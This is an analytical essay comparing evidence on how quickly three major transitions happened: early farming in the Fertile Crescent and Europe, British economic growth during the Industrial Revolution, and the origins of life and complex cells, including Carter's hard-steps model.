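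People grew plants that were still wild for a long period between gathering and domestication. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation in relation to emerging cereal cultivation* lists three signs of this: grains became larger, the wild ancestors of later crops gradually replaced other gathered plants, and weeds typical of ploughed or dug fields appeared. All three signs are indirect. Grains, for example, might also grow larger in a wetter climate. The review describes the change as slow and different in each part of the Fertile Crescent, but notes that some researchers still dispute this.

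Cultivation can change a plant without anyone intending it. When people cut ripe wheat with a sickle, ears that break apart drop many of their grains, so more of the harvest comes from tough ears that stay whole. If people sow part of that harvest, the next crop contains slightly more plants with tough ears. Torn scars, which form where tough ears are broken up by threshing, start to appear in the Fertile Crescent around 10,500 years ago and took perhaps another two thousand years to become the norm.

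A constant advantage can make such a change look sudden. Suppose that one plant in 10,000 has tough ears at first, and that each year's harvest raises the ratio of tough to brittle plants by 0.3%. Tough-eared plants stay below a tenth of the crop for about 2,300 years, then rise from a tenth to nine tenths in the next 1,500. An archaeologist with a few samples from each millennium might see a long period of wild wheat followed by a transition, although the yearly advantage of tough-eared plants never changed.

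If each harvest raised the ratio of tough ears to brittle ones by 5%, tough ears would make up half the crop in less than 200 years. *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (Bowles, 2011) cites field research suggesting that domestication could take fewer than ten human generations, as well as evidence that rice in China took as long as five thousand years. The biology therefore allowed fast change, and the slowness came from how people harvested and sowed.

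Crops also kept improving after domestication. Bowles reports that 46% of a harvest of wild einkorn, one of the first wheats, is edible, compared with 76% for modern domesticated einkorn. From this difference alone, the same weight of harvest provides 65% more food. The grain harvested per unit of seed has also risen at least fourfold in the last seven centuries.

*The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering to Plant Domestication in the Fertile Crescent* argues that even a slow transition probably consisted of distinct steps, each giving people a little more control over their food. Its list of steps draws on what foragers do today, so the order is partly a guess. But the general point is plausible, because people either set aside seed for sowing or they don't. If different villages took many such small steps at different times, the region as a whole would change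 gradually.

### Whether early farming paid

Childe and many others thought that people took up farming because it gave them a better living. Bowles tested this by comparing how much food foragers and farmers get from an hour of work. No ancient figures exist, so Bowles used data on recent foragers and on recent farmers who had only hand tools and plenty of land, along with some archaeological evidence. The hours for farming include processing the grain and growing the part of the crop that was saved for seed or spoiled in storage.

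On average, cultivation yielded 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foraging 1,662. At those rates, a family that needed 10,000 kilocalories a day would have to farm for 9.6 hours or forage for 6. Farming was also riskier, because a drought could ruin a whole harvest, while foragers could turn to many other species. Farmers also had to wait months for their food. The hourly return to farming was 63% of the return to foraging, or just under 60% after adjusting for risk and delay.

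Recent people are an imperfect substitute for ancient ones, but most of the biases make early farming look more productive than it was. Modern crops are much better than the first ones, some of the farmers had metal tools, and farming societies have pushed foragers off the richest land. The main bias the other way is that early farmers may have had more land per person, and Bowles raised all the farming figures by about 8% to allow for that. The foraging figures vary widely and come from few populations. The probability of such a difference arising by chance is below 0.5% in a test based on ranks, but nearly 8% in a test based on averages. The exact gap is therefore less reliable than the broader conclusion that early farming was probably not more productive per hour than foraging.

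It could still make sense to farm a little, because someone who plants a few seeds gives up only their least productive hours of foraging. If the least productive hour of gathering brings in 600 kilocalories and an hour of planting brings in 1,000, planting is worthwhile even when foraging averages 1,662 an hour. This explains why many groups combined some farming with foraging for a very long time, but not why farming took over, because the more people farm, the more productive the foraging hours they give up.

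Bowles suggests that farming spread because it gave groups that farmed an advantage over those that didn't, even if it made the average person worse off. Farming produced more food per unit of land, though not necessarily per hour of work. Mothers who no longer moved camp could raise more children. Farmers also had stores and livestock to defend, which gave them a reason to invest in weapons, and their larger numbers helped them push out their neighbours.

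Total output can grow even when output per person falls. If a region's population grew tenfold while food per person fell by a tenth, total food output would be nine times as large. In Hanson's series, early output follows population, so the new growth mode that begins with farming need not reflect any increase in what people could produce in an hour of work.

### Why farming began when it did

Explanations of when farming began usually start with the climate. The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, and the warmer, more stable weather that followed suited crops. This could explain why people on different continents took up farming within a few thousand years of each other. But modern humans also lived through a warm period about 125,000 years ago, and there is no evidence of farming then. A good climate may have been necessary, but something else must have changed in between, such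 as knowledge of plants or the number of people.

Settling down may also have led people to start farming. Some foragers in the Fertile Crescent lived in one place for much of the year before they had domesticated crops. People who stay put can store food, look after a field between sowing and harvest, and have children closer together. Once they have more children than the wild food nearby can support, they have a reason to grow more food.

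A third explanation is that farming depended on property rights. Hunters often share a large kill with the whole camp, but people have little reason to work for months on a field if everyone else may take the harvest. Bowles notes that theft may have been a serious problem for the first farmers, except among the few forager groups that already relied on stores and recognised individual ownership. Farming and property rights make each other more valuable, so each may have depended on the other to spread, much like the factories in the theory of industrialisation that can succeed only together. A group might forage for thousands of years and then take up farming quickly once enough of its members accepted the new property rules.

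People in the Fertile Crescent gathered many plant species but domesticated only a few, for reasons that remain unclear. Differences in yield explain this less well than one might expect. In earlier experiments, the wild ancestors of crops did not consistently yield more than related grasses, at least when the plants did not have to compete, according to *Cereal progenitors differ in stand harvest characteristics from related wild grasses* (Preece, Clamp and colleagues, 2017).

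### Slow where it began, fast where farmers moved

In the places where farming began, foraging remained important for thousands of years. *Macro-Process of Past Plant Subsistence from the Upper Paleolithic to Middle Neolithic in China* combines data from 40 sites in northern China that are 6,000 to 9,000 years old. Cereals, including wild ones, made up 21% of the 18,791 plant remains. Nutshells survive fire better than boiled grains, so this figure does not measure cereals' share of the diet, but it does not suggest that cereals had replaced wild plants.

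Elsewhere the change was much quicker, because farmers arrived with crops that others had already domesticated. In *Harvesting cereals at Tappeh Sang-e Chakhmaq and the introduction of farming in Northeastern Iran*, Pichon, Ibáñez Estevez and colleagues (2023) examined wear on sickle blades from a village outside the area where farming began. They concluded that pioneer farmers had founded the village, so farming in that part of Iran began when those farmers arrived.

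Ancient DNA shows that most of the ancestry of Europe's first farmers came from Anatolia, in modern Turkey. This suggests that farming spread across most of Europe mainly because farmers moved and replaced local foragers, rather than because the foragers learned to farm. Pottery and grain alone cannot distinguish between the two. Farming took almost 3,000 years to cross the continent, reaching Greece nearly 9,000 years ago and Britain about 6,000 years ago, but the change in any one valley could take a few generations. Key notes that ancient DNA is lacking for the African Stone Age, so archaeologists usually cannot tell whether a new toolmaking technique spread because people copied it or because the people who used it moved.

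These dates establish the order in which practices appeared, but not how fast output grew. A tool that takes ten steps to make is not necessarily twice as productive as one that takes five, and a charred grain is not evidence of the size of the harvest. This is why Bowles had to use data on recent farmers. Counts of radiocarbon dates are the nearest substitute for ancient growth rates, but they track population rather than output.

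The length of the transition does not settle the question either, because slow domestication is equally compatible with a change of growth mode and with a smooth acceleration. Rice took five thousand years to domesticate, but that is only about 2% of the time the world economy took to double in Hanson's hunting era, and Hanson's own curve spreads the shift from hunting to farming over some 2,400 years.

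## Economic records of the Industrial Revolution

English records of wages, prices, rents and harvests go back to the thirteenth century, so economic historians can try to measure how fast output grew during the Industrial Revolution, which they can't do for the start of farming. Their findings matter for forecasting because, as AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) points out, a sharp departure from earlier trends would suggest that new technologies can sometimes speed up a whole economy by themselves. But no government calculated national output at the time, and historians' estimates of it have changed a good deal since the 1960s.

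### From farm accounts to national output

One method adds up what the economy produced. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) did this for every year in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, covering England up to 1700 and Great Britain afterwards. They estimated harvests from the accounts of medieval manors, then from lists of the goods farmers left when they died, and from the eighteenth century onwards from farm accounts. They multiplied the area under each crop by its yield, subtracted seed and animal feed, and valued the rest at constant prices. In *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) put England's wheat output after seed at about 29 million bushels around 1700 (2 million acres yielding 14.4 bushels each) and nearly 49 million a century later.

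Tax and customs records provide similar evidence for industry, such as the amounts of soap, candles and paper on which makers paid duty. The number of new book titles serves as a proxy for printing output. Services are harder to measure. Broadberry and van Leeuwen assume that domestic service grew in line with population, so their figures cannot show any change in its productivity. The farm evidence has a gap between 1492 and 1553, after the manorial accounts end and before the inventories begin.

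Another method adds up incomes from wages, rents and capital. Using this method, Gregory Clark estimates that people were no better off at the time of the Industrial Revolution than 400 years earlier, whereas Broadberry and colleagues find that output per person more than doubled between 1270 and 1700. An increase in the number of days worked per year may explain part of the difference, since a labourer on the same daily wage earns more by working more days. Historians disagree about how much working time rose.

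Occupational records show that much of the movement from farming into industry took place before 1760, earlier than historians once thought. Crafts pointed out in 2014 that this raises estimates of later productivity growth in industry. If industry already employed more people in the mid-eighteenth century than once thought, fewer joined it afterwards, and output per worker must have grown faster to account for the same rise in total output.

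### From a sharp takeoff to a slow acceleration

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output surged after 1800. Charles Feinstein used their estimates to calculate productivity growth, meaning the part of output growth that additional workers and capital do not explain. He found that productivity growth rose from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% a year in the next three decades. This increase fitted the economist Walt Rostow's idea that industrial economies "take off" within a few decades.

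Two errors had exaggerated the surge. Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to correct incomes for inflation. An older index of industrial production, by Walther Hoffmann, covered only 56% of industry and scaled up the industries it covered to represent the rest. This roughly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, the two fastest-growing industries. Cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, or 7% a year. At a weight of 6%, cotton would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual industrial growth, and at 12% about 0.9.

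Harley, in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, corrected the weights and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than historians believed. Since the later level of output was better known, slower growth implied a higher starting point, and Harley's estimate of mid-eighteenth-century industrial output was nearly twice the old one. Crafts and Harley then lowered the growth estimates for the whole economy. The growth accounts in Crafts's *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019) lower the estimates of productivity growth after 1800 even further.

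Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, found similar rates with a different method, using wages and population. The table gives growth in percent a year for approximate periods, the last of which ends between 1856 and 1870, depending on the series.

| | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | After 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output, Feinstein | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Total output, Crafts and Harley | 1.0 | 1.9 | – |
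| Total output, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Productivity, Feinstein | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Productivity, Crafts | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Productivity, Bouscasse and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.5 (from 1810) | 0.5 |

The revision hardly changed the figures for the years before 1800, but it replaced the sudden jump just after 1800 with a gradual rise lasting several more decades. Because the population was growing so fast, output per person grew by only 0.25% a year between 1801 and 1830, and then by 1.2% a year until 1870.

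Famous inventions had small effects at first because few people used them. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, estimated that steam added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker before 1830, and 0.24 points a year from 1830 to 1860, with railways included. So steam alone did not transform the economy within a generation of James Watt's improved engine of 1769. But a few modernised industries, including cotton, iron and transport, account for 0.46 of the 0.78 points of annual growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1860. New technology explains most of the acceleration, although its effects took a long time to appear.

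### Where the breaks fall

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted straight trends to an updated version of the annual series, allowing the growth rate to change at a few dates. For output per person, they found:

- 0.03% a year until 1663, apart from the Black Death
- 0.84% from 1663 to 1707
- 0.27% from 1707 to 1822
- 1.03% from 1822 to 1913

The Black Death, which reached England in 1348 and killed nearly half the population, raised the level of output per person by 36% but did not change its growth rate, which remained 0.03% a year. On these figures, that jump and the spurt after 1663 produced more than four fifths of the growth in output per person between 1270 and 1700. Someone who knew only the average for the whole period, about 0.2% a year, might think progress had been slow and steady.

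In 1781, growth in total output rose from 0.60% to 2.04% a year. This break came four decades before the one in output per person because the population grew quickly in between. A curved trend after 1781 fits better than a straight one, and on that curve growth rises to a peak of 2.27% in 1857.

The breaks depend partly on the method. Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, guided by the historical account that came with the data, and then checked that nearby dates fitted less well. When they drew a smooth, flexible trend through the same figures, the differences in growth between periods were never statistically significant. The flexible trend follows the data more freely, so its growth rate at any date is much less certain. The straight trends have small margins of error because Crafts and Mills assumed that growth was constant between breaks.

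Bouscasse and colleagues avoid the output estimates altogether. With land limited, a larger population pushes wages down. Their simplest model is:

log of wages = constant + log of productivity − α × log of the number of workers

The change in wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s gives an estimate of 0.70 for α, which measures how strongly wages fall as population rises, assuming that the Black Death caused nearly all of the change. At that value, halving the population raises wages by about 62% if productivity stays the same. From 1300 to 1450 England's population halved and wages rose, and from 1450 to 1600 the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity could hardly have changed. After that, wages and population rose together, which requires higher productivity.

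The most likely date for the start of growth is 1600, but this is uncertain. The simplest model gives a 60% chance that growth started before 1640 and a 73% chance that it started before 1680. Estimated growth before 1600 is zero, with a range from −1% to 2% a decade. Kremer's population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, well inside that range. The English data are therefore consistent with both stagnation and the very slow growth expected from a long acceleration.

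The estimated size of the second break depends on how land is treated. Bouscasse and colleagues set the date of the break at 1810 in advance. If they assume land stayed equally important throughout, productivity growth jumps from 3% to 16% a decade. If they let land become less important after 1760, as coal replaced firewood and animal feed, growth rises only from 2% to 5%. Most of the apparent jump then comes from escaping a shortage of land.

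That escape was gradual. Coal supplied about 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700, 79% in 1800 and 92% in 1850. The model keeps the importance of land constant until 1760, but coal was already the main source of energy by then, so some of the productivity growth it shows after 1600 may be due to coal.

### Three explanations

Productivity was already growing before the Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament and the courts against the Crown, which is evidence against the revolution as a sudden cause of growth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate in their simplest model that productivity grew by 3.2% a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2% from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. Better protection of property may have helped growth continue, but did not start it.

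Robert Allen argues that the famous machines were invented in Britain because they were profitable there. Wages were high after the growth of the seventeenth century, and coal was cheap. A machine that costs £10 a year and saves 200 days of work pays only if a day's work costs more than a shilling, a twentieth of a pound. A slow rise in wages can lead to rapid adoption once wages pass that point. But the threshold differs by machine and place. In most of the textile industry, water power remained cheaper than steam until the 1830s. Allen's account allows for sudden changes in particular trades and gradual change in the economy as a whole.

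Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, emphasises a culture of useful knowledge, meaning the belief that people can improve their lives through science and reason, and the habit of sharing what they learn. Craftsmen had always improved their methods, but without knowing why a method worked they found it hard to keep improving it. Such a culture would spread slowly, helped by printing and literacy. Its main effect would be to stop growth from dying out, as it had after earlier periods of prosperity in Song China and elsewhere. This theory is hard to test against a break date because, as Bouscasse and colleagues note, it does not clearly imply one.

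Of the proposed explanations, the growth of trade is the most gradual. Larger markets let people specialise, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670 as English trade expanded. Crafts and Mills think this probably explains the faster growth of the late seventeenth century. Gains from specialisation should shrink once markets have spread, which would fit the slowdown after 1707. Trade would then not explain the lasting acceleration after 1822, which Crafts and Mills attribute to the new technology.

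Christiano's objection to Garfinkel is that many independent causes should average out into smooth growth unless something moved them together. The British dates give this some support because they span centuries. Printing spread from 1450, the East India Company began in 1600, coal supplied half of all energy by 1700, and the railway age began in 1830. Garfinkel's reply, that the causes reinforced one another, also has support. In Allen's account, earlier growth raised the wages that made machines worth inventing, and steam engines then made railways possible. But these links took generations to work, so they explain why growth kept speeding up better than they explain a single break.

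### Growth by equal amounts

Philippon finds that productivity rises by equal amounts each year between breaks, so growth can speed up only at a break, when the yearly amount increases. If productivity starts at 1 and gains 0.025 every year, growth begins at 2.5% but falls to 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity has doubled. The most recent break, around 1930, followed the spread of electricity. An exponential model requires many more breaks to fit the same data.

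The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology and industry, finds the evidence compelling for the twentieth century but doubts that the pattern holds over longer periods. If US productivity, set to 1 in 1947, had always risen by 0.025 a year, it would have been zero in 1907. A model with equal yearly gains within each period therefore needs smaller gains in earlier periods, even if productivity grew smoothly. A few straight lines, each steeper than the last, can also approximate a smooth curve. Philippon's model is useful for predicting productivity over a few decades, but its breaks are weak evidence that history moved in steps.

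### How long it took, and who could have noticed

If the transition runs from the first lasting rise in growth to the arrival of modern rates, its length depends on the series:

- about 210 years in the productivity estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues, from 1600 to 1810
- about 160 years in output per person, from 1663 to 1822, with a slowdown in the middle
- about 150 years in Philippon's series, from the late 1600s to the early 1800s
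- about a century in Crafts's growth accounts, where productivity growth rises from 0.05% a year in 1760–1780 to 1.34% in 1856–1873
- about 75 years in total output, from the break in 1781 to the peak in 1857

Even the shortest of these periods was longer than most people's lives. World output grew faster in the nineteenth century than Roodman's model predicted, but that growth was still slow compared with a human life.

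Even accurate annual figures would not have revealed the acceleration quickly, because the yearly growth rate in the series that Crafts and Mills used varies far more than the trend does. A rough calculation from their fitted model suggests that someone who knew the old trend exactly would have needed about 30 years of data, from the break in 1822 to the early 1850s, to be reasonably sure that growth in output per person had risen from 0.27% to 1.03%. The wait might have been somewhat shorter, since Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *British business cycles, 1270-1870*, find that recessions tended to become milder after about 1670.

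People at the time had no such figures. Britain took its first census in 1801, and the most readily available evidence, wages, was misleading. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while productivity rose, because population growth absorbed the gains. Anyone who followed cotton would have noticed the change much sooner, because its output grew 7% a year, doubling about every ten years. A Manchester mill owner in 1800 had excellent evidence of a revolution in cotton, but little way of knowing whether the rest of the economy would follow.

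## Biological evidence on the origin of life and of complex cells

People who think that progress moves in steps often begin their history with the origin of life and of the complex cell, long before farming or industry. Nobody can measure output or population that far back, and few fossils survive, so biologists rely mainly on the genes of living species, which preserve traces of their ancestry, and on the chemistry of ancient rocks.

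The best-known list of such changes comes from *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They looked for changes in how living things store and pass on information. In many of these, things that had once reproduced alone could afterwards reproduce only as parts of something larger. The list has eight entries:

- Replicating molecules came together inside compartments.
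- Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
- DNA and proteins took over from RNA, which had served as both gene and enzyme.
- Simple cells gave rise to complex ones.
- Organisms that had cloned themselves began to reproduce sexually.
- Single-celled organisms gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
- Solitary animals formed colonies in which some members never breed.
- Primate groups became human societies with language.

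Roughly the first three entries on the list concern the origin of life, and the fourth is the complex cell. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) warn in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* against reading the list as a series of milestones on the way to humans. Some transitions, such as the one that produced naked mole-rat colonies, have nothing to do with human origins.

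### From blind search to cumulative search

Before anything could copy itself, improvements in molecules could not accumulate. Suppose that a useful molecule needs 100 features, and that each has an even chance of being right. Random assembly gets all 100 right about once in 10^30 attempts. But if molecules copy themselves with occasional errors, and those with more of the right features leave more copies, the features can accumulate one at a time. At an average of two attempts per feature, this would take about 200 attempts. Real selection is much less efficient, and it works only if the half-finished molecules are already useful. Still, the difference between random assembly and selection is so large that Yudkowsky has used the first replicator as a precedent for a sudden change caused by AI.

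*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* uses protein folding to illustrate why the first replicator may have taken an extremely long time to appear. A chain of 300 amino acids could fold into more than 10^285 shapes, yet most proteins fold into the right one within seconds, because evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably. Before the first replicator, there was no evolution to select such chains.

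Copying also has to be accurate. If one letter in a hundred is copied wrongly, 37% of the copies of a 100-letter genome are perfect, but only about four in 100,000 copies of a 1,000-letter genome are. Early genomes therefore had to stay short until copying improved. The start of copying may have been a sharp break in how new chemical forms arose and persisted, even if complexity grew slowly long afterwards.

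### Dating the last common ancestor

Biologists date early life with molecular clocks. Differences between the genes of two species build up after their ancestors separate, so the number of differences shows roughly how long ago they separated. Biologists use fossils and rocks of known age to convert the differences into years. Modern methods let the rate of change vary between lineages.

Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, used this method to date the most recent organism from which all known cellular life descends. They studied five pairs of genes, each produced by a duplication before that ancestor lived. Both copies have since passed through the same splits between species, so each split can be dated twice. They used 13 calibrations and assumed that the collision that formed the Moon, about 4.51 billion years ago, sterilised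 the Earth. Their best estimate is that the ancestor lived 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion.

This ancestor was not the first living thing. Moody and colleagues estimate that it had about 2,600 proteins, as many as a modern bacterium might have, and an early immune system, presumably against viruses. It lived among other organisms that left no known descendants. If they are right, life went from chemistry to something like a modern bacterium within about 180 to 420 million years of the Moon-forming collision, and complex cells took at least another two billion years to appear.

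The protein count is extrapolated from the genomes of living microbes, and only 399 gene families both occur in the two main groups of simple cells and have at least a 75% probability of having been present. The date is about half a billion years older than the earliest suggested chemical traces of life, found in 3.7-billion-year-old rocks. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us*, adds that processes unrelated to life can influence such evidence. The early date is plausible, but it depends heavily on the molecular clock.

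### The assembly of the complex cell

Bacteria and a similar group, the archaea, are prokaryotes, which have small and fairly simple cells. Animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms are eukaryotes. Their cells have a nucleus that holds the DNA, an internal skeleton, inner membranes and, in nearly all cases, mitochondria, which supply energy. Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that came to live inside an archaeon, an arrangement known as endosymbiosis. Over time, the bacterium lost most of its genes or passed them to its host, and neither could live alone anymore.

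No species survives from the intermediate stages in the evolution of complex cells. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for traces of those stages in duplicated genes. Many parts of the complex cell depend on genes that arose when an older gene duplicated and one copy gained a new function. Kay and colleagues dated duplications in 135 gene trees, 95 for genes from archaea and 40 for genes from bacteria.

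| Event | Billion years ago |
|---|---|
| The host's ancestors separate from their closest known relatives | 3.05–2.79 |
| Genes for the internal skeleton begin to duplicate | about 2.8 |
| The mitochondrion's ancestors separate from their closest known relatives | 2.37–2.13 |
| The partnership is under way | about 2.2 |
| Last common ancestor of living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 |

About 85% of the duplications in genes from archaea came before the host cell merged with the bacterium. Kay and colleagues conclude that the host already had an elaborate skeleton, inner membranes and the beginnings of a nucleus at the time of the merger. The merger was a discrete event, since one cell either lives inside another or it doesn't. But if these dates are right, it happened in the middle of a process that lasted more than a billion years.

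The date of a duplication is only the earliest possible date for a gene's new function, which may have evolved much later. The evidence that the host's parts were old is therefore weaker than the duplication dates suggest. The study also leaves out genes found only in eukaryotes, including most of the genes for nuclear pores. Other studies put the last common ancestor of eukaryotes anywhere from 2.39 to 0.95 billion years ago.

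The lack of surviving intermediates once suggested a much faster change. Lane (2011), in *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, argued that a large, stable population of half-complex cells would have split into many species, some of which should still exist. He concluded that the transition must have happened quickly, in a small, unstable population. But the intermediates could also have lasted a long time and then gone extinct.

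### A corner in gene length

*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, by Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025), describes a sharp change that arises from smooth growth. They compared gene lengths in 33,627 genomes and modelled genes as changing in length by random percentages over time. In the model, average gene length grows exponentially, doubling about every 690 million years from the last common ancestor to the present.

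Protein length behaves differently. Three letters of DNA code for one amino acid, so in bacteria a longer gene means a longer protein. Once the average gene reaches about 1,500 letters, proteins stop getting longer. Nearly all the additional DNA is non-coding, meaning that it does not specify protein, though it can help to control when and how the cell uses the gene. Beyond that point:

non-coding share of a gene = 1 − 1,500 ÷ average gene length

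The non-coding share is zero at 1,500 letters, half at 3,000 and nine tenths at 15,000. Muro and colleagues call the change "abrupt and yet continuous". The slope of the curve changes suddenly but the curve doesn't jump, as when a growth rate changes. They suggest that finding useful proteins by trial and error became too hard as proteins got longer, and that non-coding DNA offered another way to become more complex. *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred* finds a similar contrast in the number of genes. A genome twice as long has nearly twice as many genes in prokaryotes, but only about 25% more in eukaryotes.

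These patterns come from species alive today, and the corner appears when those species are ordered by gene length, not by date. Muro and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring a historical process from its present-day outcome. The corner in gene length is well supported, but its date is not. They date it to 2.6 billion years ago by assuming that the last common ancestor lived 3.6 billion years ago and that genes took a billion years to reach the critical length. If the ancestor lived 4.2 billion years ago, as Moody and colleagues estimate, the same calculation gives 3.2 billion, which is before the host's lineage separated from other known archaea, according to Kay and colleagues.

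### Did mitochondria remove an energy limit?

Nick Lane and William Martin proposed in 2010 that bacteria stayed simple because they lacked the energy to support large genomes. Bacteria produce much of their energy on their outer membrane. A bacterium that doubles in width has four times as much membrane but eight times as much volume to supply. It could fold more membrane inside itself, but Lane argues that cells need genes close to these membranes to control them. Giant bacteria therefore carry many complete copies of their genome. Mitochondria also hold genes close to their membranes, but this takes little energy because each keeps only a small remnant of its original genome.

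By Lane's figures, an average single-celled eukaryote has nearly 5,000 times the power of an average bacterium. Bacterial genomes rarely exceed about 10 million letters, while some eukaryotic genomes reach 100 billion. Lane thinks mitochondria made this growth in genome size possible but did not cause it. But the difference in power comes entirely from size, since the average eukaryotic cell weighs about 15,000 times as much and uses less energy per gram. The dispute is therefore about whether cells could have become so large without mitochondria.

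Lynch and Marinov (2017), in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, found no sign of such a limit. They measured energy in molecules of ATP, which cells make and then spend to power their chemistry. Across cells whose volumes differed by a factor of 10,000, the cost of building a cell was:

billions of ATP = 27 × volume^0.97

with volume in cubic micrometres. Doubling a cell's volume nearly doubles its cost, and prokaryotes and eukaryotes lie on the same line. The enzymes that make ATP also take up only about 1% of a bacterium's outer membrane, so a shortage of space there seems unlikely. Mitochondria even have a price, because building their membranes uses about 15% of a small eukaryotic cell's growth budget.

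Martin (2025) objects in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* that Lynch and Marinov count 23.5 ATP for making an amino acid, when the bacterium *E. coli* uses about 0.28. The higher figure includes the energy the cell could have gained by burning the ingredients instead. Lynch defended the method, and Martin (2026) replied in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* that by this method *E. coli* would need 44 billion ATP per division, about four times what it makes.

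The two figures measure different things. *E. coli* makes roughly half a gram of new cells from a gram of glucose. If it burned all that glucose, it could make about 50 billion ATP per division, so 44 billion is a reasonable estimate of how much ATP the glucose could yield. Martin is right that the cell does not use that much ATP. But a method that overstates every cell's energy use by a similar factor would shift the whole line without hiding a break in it. Martin also calculates that the first mitochondria could easily have doubled the host's energy supply, given certain assumptions about the host and the genes it acquired. That would be a real advantage, though far smaller than a factor of 5,000.

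*The role of mitochondrial energetics in the origin and diversification of eukaryotes* (2022) finds that prokaryotes of 1 to 1,000 cubic micrometres, a range that probably includes the first eukaryotes, would have had enough membrane, but larger and faster-dividing ones would not. Mitochondria may therefore have made little difference at first and become essential only as eukaryotes diversified. This would resemble steam power, which had almost no effect on British growth for decades after Watt's engine. In any case, a smooth trend across living cells of different sizes cannot show how quickly their ancestors changed in size.

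### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter asked in 1983 why humans appeared so late. The Earth was about 5 billion years old, half the Sun's expected lifespan of 10 billion. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, people should find themselves on a younger planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence, because evolution and the lifespans of stars seemed unrelated. Carter therefore concluded that it usually takes far longer, so on most planets the star dies first. On the few planets where intelligence evolves in time, it tends to evolve late.

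Carter attributed the long wait to a few hard steps, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If a planet needs n such steps in a fixed order, and each has a tiny, constant chance of happening per year, the chance of completing all of them by time t is proportional to t^n. With four steps, doubling the time available makes success 16 times as likely.

The spacing of the steps follows from the same assumptions. Among the rare planets that complete all n steps within a time T, every possible set of dates in the right order is about equally likely. The steps therefore divide T into n + 1 gaps that are equal on average:

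expected gap = T ÷ (n + 1)

Four steps in 5 billion years fall about a billion years apart, with a billion years left at the end. This spacing doesn't depend on how difficult each step is. A step with an average wait of 100 billion years and one with an average wait of 100 trillion years take equally long on the planets where both succeed, because any planet where either took longer has run out of time.

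Carter proposed only one or two hard steps, because the Sun still had half its life ahead. Later models suggest that plants, at least, will die out in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years, from heat or a lack of carbon dioxide. If a billion years remain out of 5.5 billion, the formula suggests four or five steps. Mills and colleagues found that the five most popular candidates were the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.92 billion the formula gives for five steps.

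This match is less impressive than it looks, because the model's gaps are equal only on average. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the standard deviation of a gap is almost 0.8 billion years. Only about one successful planet in ten would have all four gaps between the steps longer than half a billion years. The candidate steps are therefore spaced more evenly than we would expect from the model. This may be partly because of how they were chosen, since Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson proposed even spacing as a test of whether a step was hard. If researchers use spacing to choose the steps, the spacing is no longer independent evidence for the model.

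Life's early start is also compatible with the model. If the planet became habitable 4.5 billion years ago, the first of five hard steps would happen within 300 million years on about a quarter of successful planets. The early start therefore does not show that life begins easily.

### Windows that opened in turn

Mills and colleagues think that there may have been no hard steps at all. The main reason for believing in them is that each candidate seems to have happened only once. They give three other explanations for this:

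- **Lost evidence.** A step may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out. Most plants and algae inherited their light-capturing structures from one ancient merger with a bacterium, which biologists long considered unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures separately, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.
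- **Early occupation.** The first organisms to make a change may fill the available habitat and outcompete any newcomers.
- **Destroyed conditions.** A successful organism may change the planet so much that the same step can't happen again. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, for instance, which would probably prevent life from starting afresh.

If the steps were not improbable, something else must have delayed them. Mills and colleagues suggest that each had to wait for a suitable environment, which would explain why humans appeared late. Their main example is oxygen. Eukaryotes probably needed at least 0.001 to 0.4% of today's level, which the atmosphere had reached by about 2.2 billion years ago. Humans need more than half of today's level, and open fires need nearly 90%. Oxygen has stayed that high only for about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history.

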